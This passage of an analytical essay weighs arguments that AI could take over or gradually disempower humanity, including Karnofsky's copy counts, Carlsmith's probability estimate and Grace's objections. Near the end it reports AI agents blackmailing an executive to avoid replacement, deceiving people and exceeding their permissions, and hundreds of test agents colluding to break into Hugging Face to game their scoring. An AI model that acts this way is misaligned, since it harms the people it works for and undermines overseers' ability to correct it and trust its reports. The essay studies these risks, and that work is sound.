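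In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from later that year, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. Local allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. An AI might gain power the same way, by advising one human faction until it became that faction's real ruler.

Critics replied that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books. He noted that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too, and that Afonso succeeded without any plague. Disease may have mattered more than this suggests. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his death set off the civil war. Afonso is a weaker example than Cortés or Pizarro, because he wanted strategic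 ports and not whole empires. In tropical Africa, where disease killed Europeans instead of their opponents, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

The allies also complicate the story. Commenters on the talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were rivals who sought allies against one another, and that the Spanish left most local power structures in place for years. The Tlaxcalans, who fought beside Cortés, kept a favoured status afterwards. They may have seen the war as a successful use of foreigners against the Aztecs.

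The Spanish had advantages over the Aztecs in equipment, experience and perhaps organisation, but there is no reason to think they were more intelligent. This fits the cultural account of human power better than Russell's. Still, the cases make it plausible that a party with a modest lead could take over if its opponents were divided.

### Why the cleverest people seldom rule

The cleverest people seldom run countries, which suggests that ability brings power less reliably than Premise 2 implies. Leo Szilard was among the first to see how a nuclear chain reaction could work, and in July 1945 he and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The petition had no effect, and the scientists who knew how to build the bomb did not decide how it was used.

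Cognitive ability brings some advantage. Klotz notes that it is among the strongest predictors of people's income and occupational status. But few clever people end up ruling a country, partly because many don't want to. Winning elections and holding coalitions together also takes different abilities from winning physics prizes, and successful politicians tend to be strong in the political ones. Premise 2 counts persuasion and organisation among the relevant abilities, so a persuasive president with average grades is not a counterexample.

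Differences in ability between people are also small compared with the combined ability of the people in a state. The cleverest person has one body and 24 hours a day, and can't outthink an army, a civil service and a few million voters at once. This reply helps the argument if AI outperforms people working together. If AI is only somewhat better than the best individuals, people might be able to keep it in a position like Szilard's, through the laws, loyalties and chains of command that already stop clever people from taking over.

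However, a small advantage can sometimes grow very large. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk observed that the richest people are not a million times cleverer, luckier or more hard-working than average, but were good enough to stay on top of a business that could grow to the size of the world economy. The effect of even a modest lead therefore depends largely on whether it can compound.

### How much the comparisons can show

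Comparisons like these can refute sweeping claims, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely an outcome is. The conquistadors are a counterexample to the view that a small force can't take over a large society, and Szilard is a counterexample to the view that power always goes to the cleverest. But only one species dominates through research and organisation, and Kokotajlo chose his three conquests because they succeeded. When asked about failures, he guessed that between six and a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. A fairer test would count every meeting between a more capable group and a less capable one, including those that ended in trade or stalemate. Even those cases would differ from AI, because none of the weaker groups built the stronger one.

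Kokotajlo himself wrote that his cases are suggestive but don't prove anything about AI, and the same seems true of the gorilla comparison. It is a reason to take Premise 2 seriously, but estimating the premise's probability requires knowing how greater capability would turn into power.

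## How capability turns into power

A more capable party gains power by using its abilities, for example to invent, earn, persuade, plan or organise. Each also requires something that intelligence can't supply, such as laboratories, starting capital or other people's trust. How often Premise 2 holds depends largely on how easily AI could get these things.

### Five channels

Research and new technology get the most attention as routes from capability to power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research. A lead of a few months could then keep growing until nobody could catch up. The leader could use its AI to design drone swarms and other new weapons, or missile defences that make a rival's nuclear weapons useless.

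After AI designs a weapon, someone still has to build and test it, which takes factories, materials and time. Even AI research needs experiments, which use the same chips that AI researchers would run on. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that an AI company might use 10 percent of its computing power for experiments and the rest for serving customers and training the next model. It argues that if an AI researcher's ideas were only as good as the best human researcher's, the company should run no copies of it and use the chips for experiments instead. This assumes that human researchers already have more good ideas than they can test.

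Earning and investing need less equipment. An AI could trade shares, sell software or do remote office work, but it would need starting money, customers, and a bank account in the name of someone the law recognises. To get rich, it would also need to be better than other AI, because competition pushes down the price of any job machines can do. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. An AI well ahead of its rivals might still get rich while its lead lasted.

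In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that one set of tests measured only whether people believed a claim or, at most, whether they would give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Their prediction may well be right, but an AI could also get human help by paying people or promising them good positions later. Those people would have their own reasons to help, as Cortés's allies did when they fought beside him.

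Strategy requires good information, the authority to act on it, and enough reserves to survive mistakes. A small edge can be worth a lot to a party that can use it often. The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* gives the example of a team video game in which 1,500 extra rating points triple a player's odds of winning. The best players are about 12,000 points above average, so in an otherwise average game their odds are 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. Similarly, someone with a 55 percent chance of winning each of a thousand small, independent contests has about a 99.9 percent chance of winning most of them. A small edge adds up this way only if no single loss is fatal, so an AI whose owners would switch it off after its first hostile move can't rely on having many attempts.

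Copies of an AI could coordinate more easily than people, because they have the same skills and nobody has to train them one by one. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a developer with twice the computing power gets four times the output, because it can run more copies and each copy uses its chips more efficiently. Copies still need servers and a way to communicate. To act as one party, they also need the same aims, and copies working for rival companies may have instructions to compete with each other. Copies will also tend to make the same mistakes, which a committee of different people might catch.

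### Why numbers may matter more than brilliance

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could overpower humanity even if it were no smarter than people. He thought ordinary human abilities would suffice if there were enough copies of the AI, whereas Bostrom had imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers", such as the ability to invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky set aside why AI systems would turn against people and asked what would happen if they did so together.

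His estimate relies on training an AI taking far more computation than running it. He supposed that training the first human-level AI, around 2036, would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. With as much computation as it used for training, the developer could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or run several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

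The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run on fewer chips each, so there might soon be billions of them. Karnofsky compared them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. People could try to unplug the servers, but he expected such a large population to find a way around this, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent servers for it.

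The number of AI copies matters because running a company, an army or a research programme mostly takes a lot of competent work, and one brilliant mind can do only a little of it. A hundred million good engineers could search every widely used program for security holes, which no genius could do alone. The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is that it requires all the copies to work together. He assumed they would in order to see what would follow, and said little about how likely that is.

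Speed has a similar effect. A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person can do ten years of desk work in one. *Counting AGIs* quotes a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of perhaps 100 million human-equivalent AIs that would soon run at more than ten times human speed. They would do as much thinking as a billion people and would finish urgent work much sooner than those people would.

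### How many copies could run in 2026

Karnofsky's figures describe a future training run, but the same method works for chips that already exist. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's chip production data, which implies the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026 if the trend has held. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second using 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's documentation, so together the chips could do about 10²³ operations per second.

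The number of copies depends on how much of that speed the chips reach in practice and how much computation each copy needs. Chips that run AI models spend much of their time waiting for data, so 30 percent of the rated speed is a reasonable guess. Karnofsky took his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" study, whose central estimate is about ten times higher, so the last row of the table uses 10¹⁵.

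| Share of rated speed | Operations per second per copy | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10¹⁴ | About 1 billion |
| 30 percent | 10¹⁴ | About 300 million |
| 30 percent | 10¹⁵ | About 30 million |

Other methods give similar answers. In October 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on the best models, or billions based on efficient open ones. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimated that an H100 does about as much in half an hour as an expert does in an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 50 million H100s would do the work of 100 million experts working at once. Because chips can run around the clock, this equals about 420 million people working 40-hour weeks. There are roughly a billion knowledge workers worldwide.

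The hardware for a population like Karnofsky's therefore more or less exists, ten years earlier than he supposed. It is much less clear whether each copy could do the work of a person. In October 2025, Epoch AI researchers estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", though these could handle only a few kinds of work. AI can do many more tasks now, but MIRI expects systems short of superhuman AI to combine superhuman skills with subhuman ones. A workforce like that could get stuck on the tasks it does badly.

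The copies would also run on computers that other people own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A single developer has much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to run about 10 million copies under the assumptions in the table's middle row. Even 300 million copies would have little secure power as long as the chips' owners could switch them off.

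### The gap between capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to the step from capability to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* they accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring much power. By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to power-to. Like Vinding, they trace human power to accumulated knowledge and tools more than to biology, and they regard AI as another of these tools. They think AI on its own should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it would be the more intelligent of the two.

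Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions where human limits, especially speed, hold people back badly, as in chess. Elsewhere, people can often leave the work that requires speed to a narrow tool and keep control of the whole system, as they do with nuclear reactors. In some other fields, such as predicting elections, Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the best possible performance because so much depends on chance. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", replied that there was no reason for evolution to have made people the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim was never about biology. Better polls and training improve human forecasts, and AI may help with both, but they don't think huge amounts of computation give the decisive advantage in forecasting that they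 give in chess.

The guide also restates their thesis as the claim that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. This bears directly on Premise 2, because a system can't remove external limits by improving its own design. Narayanan's 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes a race between people using AI and AI acting alone. He thinks the people using AI can win, though he accepts that a future discontinuity could make the framework wrong.

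Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate capability from power. Their comparison between AI and people who use AI is less reassuring, because people can stop adding anything to what the AI does alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would be superfluous. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the same will happen in few important fields, but nobody yet knows whether they are right.

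Their view is also partly a recommendation. Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, and he wants law and politics to prevent it. He and Kapoor would presumably agree that AI could gain a lot of power if people let it. One way this could happen is through competition, since they expect firms that require a human to approve every AI decision to lose out to firms with less safe arrangements. They hope markets will favour well-controlled AI because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors, but this pressure would weaken as AI made fewer errors.

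### Long-range plans in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it would be much better than people at long-term strategy. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design. A goal is long-term if nobody can be confident in the plan until people have carried it out, as with a strategy for a country. They think the contest that matters is between AI that makes long-term plans and people who make their own plans with help from short-term AI. To illustrate it, they imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI.

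Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, because small unknowns grow over time and limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. A powerful computer model predicts the weather a few days ahead far better than a rule of thumb, but for a date a year away it does no better than the seasonal average. If business and politics are like this, extra intelligence eventually stops helping. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which male doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. If leadership depended mainly on this kind of skill, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

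The Swedish figures are only limited evidence that cognitive skill matters little for power. Among chief executives, cognitive scores rise with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, so cognitive skill may matter more when decisions affect more people. The differences between Swedish men are also tiny compared with the gap between AI and humans that Premise 1 assumes.

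Power often doesn't require prediction. A ship's captain can't forecast the wind a month ahead, but can usually reach port by responding to each day's weather. An AI could likewise gain power without a long-term plan if it consistently reacted faster and better than its rivals. Some advantages also build up over time. Money, factories and technology are useful in almost any future, so a party has reason to acquire them even if it has no idea what the world will look like in twenty years.

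Another reason for doubt, Barak and Edelman argued, is that long tasks are hard to learn. If each step carries a 1 percent risk of a dead end, an AI will finish 37 percent of 100-step tasks but only 0.004 percent of 1,000-step tasks, so it will rarely have a success to learn from on the longer ones. Developers have made more progress than this suggests. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's finding that AI went from completing 30-second tasks in March 2023 to 15-minute tasks by February 2025, and the best systems now manage tasks of several hours. But someone can grade these tasks at the end, so success at them is weak evidence of skill at strategy over decades.

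The human-run firm would also have to trust its AI engineers. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI with long-term goals might do well at short tasks in training so that its developers wouldn't change those goals. If so, the human chief executive would be relying on engineers with their own long-term goals.

### Experiments, factories and slow adoption

Even where more intelligence would help, other steps often limit how quickly AI can produce results. Narayanan points out in his keynote that the hard part of developing a medicine is the clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. An AI might think of the right drug in a minute, but nobody would know it was right until the trials ended. In software, he estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. The rest includes finding out what customers need,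 testing the product and maintaining it. If AI made the coding instant, a project would still take about two-thirds as long as before.

Adoption is slow too. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, which didn't work. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory, with power wherever they needed it. Narayanan expects companies to take decades to reorganise around AI. One obstacle is that AI agents are still unreliable. His team found that over roughly two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

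These bottlenecks slow down everyone, including people who use AI, so they affect how fast the world changes more than who ends up with most of the power. But they favour whoever already owns the factories, hospitals and laboratories, and for now those owners are people. Electricity may be a poor guide to how long this advantage would last, because a capable AI, unlike electricity, could plan a factory's reorganisation itself or help start a new firm with no old layout to rearrange.

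Mathematics has very few of these bottlenecks, which is one reason AI has advanced so fast there. In his keynote, Narayanan said language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except perhaps on Paul Erdős's problems. AI has since solved problems far more famous than those, so a lack of creativity is no longer a good reason to doubt Premise 2. But solving math problems is not much like acting in the world. A proof is complete once a person or a computer has checked it. Nobody has to build a factory, recruit patients or win a vote, and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

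Evidence from other sciences is more mixed. Turing Post describes ASI-Bench, a test of 60 research projects from eleven sciences. AI systems did far worse without a written procedure, even when they were given the name of the method. Governments and large companies seldom have a written procedure for their most important decisions, so an AI with this weakness would struggle to steer events. Present systems have this weakness, but a superhuman AI would by definition have overcome it.

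### Illustration: shares of influence

A simple formula shows how capability and resources might combine. The numbers are invented. Suppose that each party's influence is its capability multiplied by its resources, such as money, machines and legal authority, and that its share is this product divided by the total for all parties:

share of influence = (capability × resources) ÷ (total of capability × resources)

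Give people a capability of 1 and an AI a capability of 10, and let the AI have a thousandth of the world's resources. The AI's product is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, and people's is 1 × 0.999 = 0.999. The AI's share is 0.01 ÷ 1.009, or about 1 percent. Its share rises quickly as people delegate resources to it:

| AI's share of resources | AI twice as capable | AI 10 times as capable | AI 100 times as capable |
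|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 9 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 53 percent | 92 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent | 91 percent | 99 percent |

An AI ten times as capable as people has half the influence once it controls an eleventh of the resources. It could earn that share. If its resources grew by 50 percent a year and everyone else's by 3 percent, it would need about 12 years to go from a thousandth of the total to an eleventh. People could also hand over that share in a single decision, and competition might give them reason to.

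Barak and Edelman in effect argue that the capability figure for long-term strategy is close to 1. If it were 1.2, an AI with a tenth of the resources would have only 12 percent of the influence. The formula also leaves out bottlenecks and treats resources as belonging to whoever is using them. If people can take back the resources they have delegated, and can tell when they should, much of the influence in the table is still theirs. That influence becomes the AI's own if taking the resources back would mean shutting down power grids and payment systems that people can no longer run without the AI.

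## Takeover: AI systems seizing power

People might fail to take back resources from AI because they have come to depend on it, or because the AI systems refuse to return them. Premise 3 is that less capable humans cannot lastingly direct how AI uses its power. The most direct way for this to come true is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes.

The usual argument for expecting a takeover has four steps: some AI systems will pursue goals, power helps with most goals, these systems' goals will differ from what people want, and the systems will be able to win a contest for power. A misaligned system that can't gain power doesn't threaten human control, and neither does a very capable system that has no use for power.

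### From goals to power

Developers have an obvious reason to build AI that pursues goals: they can then name an outcome and leave the system to work out how to reach it. Bales adds that goals might emerge during training without anyone intending them.

Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. An AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to sell shoes would both benefit from more money, and neither could make further progress once switched off. An AI could have these reasons without hating anyone. But a reason to seek power can be too weak to act on, just as most people who would like more money don't rob banks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power, because that depends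 on the system and its constraints.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argued that seeking power would set AI apart from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI that sought power would respond to attempts to stop it.

The third step is that the goals will differ from ours, because developers can't write a goal into a modern AI directly. Training is more like a search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, and systems with quite different goals might get the same score. Bostrom argued that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily fix a bad goal. In Carlsmith's example, an AI designed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets more intelligent.

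Carlsmith notes that an AI might be hard to deter in a contest with people, since it could keep backup copies of itself and might have no known location to retaliate against. People would have advantages too. For example, almost all of the world's infrastructure is built for human use.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier claims are true.

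| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would do for it, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 20.8 percent |
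| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 13.5 percent |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Conclusion A needs only the first five claims, because AI that seized power and then created a wonderful civilisation would still have determined the future. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent, but gave no new figures for the separate claims. He considered all the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

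The first two claims look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents doing significant engineering work inside AI companies, including some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Setting the probability of both to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives a combined probability of about 10 percent.

Multiplying many probabilities can also mislead. Carlsmith acknowledged that people struggle to assume the earlier claims are true when they judge the later ones. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra claim lowers the final probability. He tried a version with three claims and still got about 5 percent, but by then he was used to his original figures.

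Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, objected that the risk is more naturally described as a list of alternatives, any of which would be enough for disaster. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues similarly that Carlsmith should have asked how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid a catastrophe. To reach that state, people might have to learn to make AI safe, get every leading developer to do so, and keep this up for decades. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps would lower the estimated chance of survival rather than the estimated chance of catastrophe. Since the framing can push the total either way, the individual claims are more informative.

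The biggest disagreements are about the later claims. Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2023 gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three claims, but only 25 percent to the trillion-dollar damage and 5 percent to that damage growing into the disempowerment of humanity. Their overall estimate was 1 percent. Superforecasters turned out to underestimate the pace of AI progress, but these reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith mainly because they expected people to contain the problem, not because they expected slower progress.

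Carlsmith took this possibility seriously. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. He expected smaller failures to come first and to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He also saw that these responses could fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from the failures. Safe systems might cost more or do less, so that cautious developers fell behind reckless ones. And a misaligned system might behave well for years, until it had a good chance of seizing power.

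### The view that takeover is nearly certain

MIRI is far more pessimistic, and expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky put the same view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are nearly certain that building such AI would cause extinction, but less certain that anyone will build it, and MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent the catastrophe.

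The gap between MIRI and Carlsmith is smaller than it first appears, because his 5 percent includes the chance that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070. MIRI considers it very likely that superintelligent AI would pursue goals and that they would be the wrong ones. Treating Carlsmith's first three claims as certain and keeping his other figures raises his estimate to about 25 percent. Near certainty also requires believing that people will almost always fail to correct the problem in time.

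One reason to think an AI takeover is nearly certain is that AI might quickly pass the stage where its failures are serious but people can still recover. MIRI notes that AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against even the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best. At that speed, people would have little time to learn from warnings. However, AI's wider abilities have improved more gradually, and there have already been warnings, so people have a chance to correct problems, though they may not use it well. Near certainty seems too strong when the outcome depends so heavily on how governments and companies will behave.

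### What an AI would gain by ruling people

Even an AI with a lot of power might not want to rule anyone. Bales assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will gain substantial power and won't care about human flourishing, and asked what would happen to people.

An AI would not have to tyrannise people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off, the two motives he gives for ruling them. A rich AI could hire people, and could perhaps protect itself by keeping them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do.

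Tyranny is more likely if the AI's goals are broad in scope, because it would then have reason to get as much work as it could out of people and to treat even slight interference as a threat. Systems with narrow goals would have little reason to take over. The one exception Bales allows is that, if seizing control were easy enough, many such systems might agree to do it together and then use that control to serve each member's goal. He thinks this requires strong assumptions about how powerful the systems are and how well they coordinate.

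Bales uses "Goldilocks zone" for the middle range of capability in which AI can overpower people but still has something to gain or fear from them. AI that improved gradually would pass through this range and might leave people alone afterward. But the range might not exist, if any AI strong enough to rule people would already have no need to rule them.

An AI above this range could still ruin people by taking the resources they live on. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need not hate you, since "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Bales points out that this danger doesn't depend on people being useful or threatening, though it requires the AI to have extremely broad goals. The middle range therefore matters mostly for domination, and an AI could disenfranchise humanity, the subject of Conclusion A, without ever giving a person an order.

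An AI might also gain less by force than by trade. Even the winner of a war suffers losses. People under attack would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and other AI systems might take their side. Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. If AI is similar, trade with people would do more to restrain a single advanced system than to restrain many systems that could trade with each other. Trade can also be a source of power, as critics of China's Belt and Road lending have argued.

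Trade only protects people who have something to sell. An AI has less reason to buy human labour as machines get cheaper, and less reason to avoid a fight as its lead over humans grows. Trade is therefore a good reason to doubt that a moderately capable AI would attack, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superhuman one would. Carlsmith considers whether people might end up sharing power with misaligned systems they could not remove, but he doubts that this would be stable, since systems with long-term goals would still have reason to seek more power.

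Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful. He thinks the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that AI will be far more capable than people and will pursue broad goals without limit. But he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. Superhuman capability alone isn't enough for Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, because a very capable system could still have narrow goals.

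### Goals without a drive to control everything

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts questioned whether useful AI would have the kind of goals that make takeover attractive. Grace distinguished between systems that push towards an outcome and systems that maximise it. A maximiser always takes the action it expects to score best on a fixed measure of success, so it has some reason to control anything that could affect the score. Many useful systems need not work this way. Grace imagined a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a strange new way to do so.

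Grace expects customers to prefer AI systems that behave more like rule-following robots than like maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If maximisers are as dangerous as people fear, they will also cause smaller disasters for their owners, giving them a reason to buy something else. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might act like a person trying to make the chain profitable, without ever considering taking power.

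Even a system that pursues its goals single-mindedly has to weigh the benefits of takeover against the effort and resources it would require. Grace gives the example of her own wish for some good romance. Controlling the universe would probably help a little, but it would take far more effort than that goal justifies. Takeover would presumably be easier for an AI than for her, but she thinks people who worry about takeover have not shown that it would be easy enough to be the best plan for most goals.

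She also doubts that AI's goals will be very far from ours. Image generators learned what human faces look like from examples, and they rarely leave out the nose. If AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, its values might differ from ours no more than one person's differ from another's. The main worry about this comparison is that a system with quite different goals might pretend to share ours in order to pass its tests, whereas anyone can see when a picture of a face is wrong. Carlsmith regards such pretence as possible but fairly specific behaviour, because the system would have to care about what happened after testing, expect to benefit from release, and avoid getting caught.

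Carlsmith's argument partly avoids Grace's objection, because it relies on AI systems that make plans and understand how power would affect them, not on systems that maximise something. He gave an 80 percent chance of strong incentives to build such systems. The other 20 percent covers worlds rather like Grace's, in which collections of specialised systems do most of the work. Bales's coalition of modest systems is another reply to Grace, but it applies only if takeover requires little effort.

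Grace's last objection is that the same reasoning would prove that corporations are about to destroy us. Corporations seek power, can do far more than any individual, and pursue goals that don't quite match what people want, yet people can mostly manage the problems they cause. Carlsmith's report suggests that corporations are different because they depend on human abilities and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a company with no people in it. A chief executive who ordered a massacre would need a lot of employees to agree. Grace anticipated a reply like this and said that the argument for AI risk should then mention the difference, which seems fair. She thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern but saw no good case that it was overwhelmingly likely.

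### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

When Grace was writing, there were few capable AI agents to observe, and early evidence came mostly from invented situations. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email, and many of them blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Experiments like this show what a model might do under pressure, but the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious way to avoid replacement. METR gave little weight to such demonstrations when it assessed the risk from real systems.

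That assessment, in early 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. It judged that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But it thought they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

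In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

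This is some of the best evidence so far that power helps with ordinary goals. Passing a test is a modest aim, yet it led hundreds of agents to seek access and information that nobody had granted them. Unlike Grace's household robot, they spent days searching for new and strange ways to pass. They also cooperated on a large scale without being told to, and METR found that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Whether AIs would cooperate like this had seemed a weak point in Karnofsky's picture of vast numbers of AI copies working together.

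But the agents' goals do not appear to have included power that would outlast the test, which fits METR's earlier findings and Bales's account of narrow goals. The agents also did far less harm than Carlsmith's fourth claim requires. Broad, lasting goals are still the part of the takeover argument with the least direct evidence.

The lack of such evidence is only partly reassuring, because an AI that had long-term goals and understood its position would have reason to hide those goals until it could win. METR found in early 2026 that agents were still much worse at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering, so if many had been seeking lasting power, some would probably have been caught. This inference will get weaker as agents become better at hiding what they do.

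## Gradual disempowerment: replacement through competition

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were breaking rules, so people had an obvious reason to stop them. People might also lose control of the future without any AI breaking rules or seizing power. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence because AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Every step could be legal and popular, and each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

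### Christiano's early versions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the basic idea in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). He argued that human wishes are almost the only force that pushes the world steadily towards a goal. Organisations are a partial exception, because a company can pursue aims that nobody in it cares about. But companies consist of people working for other people, which limits how far this can go. Christiano thought it would be surprising, for example, to find PepsiCo controlling 30 percent of the world's resources and using them for a mission no human found interesting. If machines did a company's managing, investing and designing, that limit would weaken. People might try to keep making every decision, but 7 billion of them could hardly manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, a thousand for each person.

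Christiano also predicted much faster growth and much lower wages. He considered the loss of human influence more speculative than either, and easier to prevent through regulation or other coordination, but more important in the long run.

He told a more detailed story in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force could use it to raise the public's reported sense of security, and eventually the easiest way to do that might be to hide failures and suppress complaints. Investors would own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was making a difference. For a while people would notice these problems and choose better measures, until the system became too complicated for human reasoning to repair. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He thought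 people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

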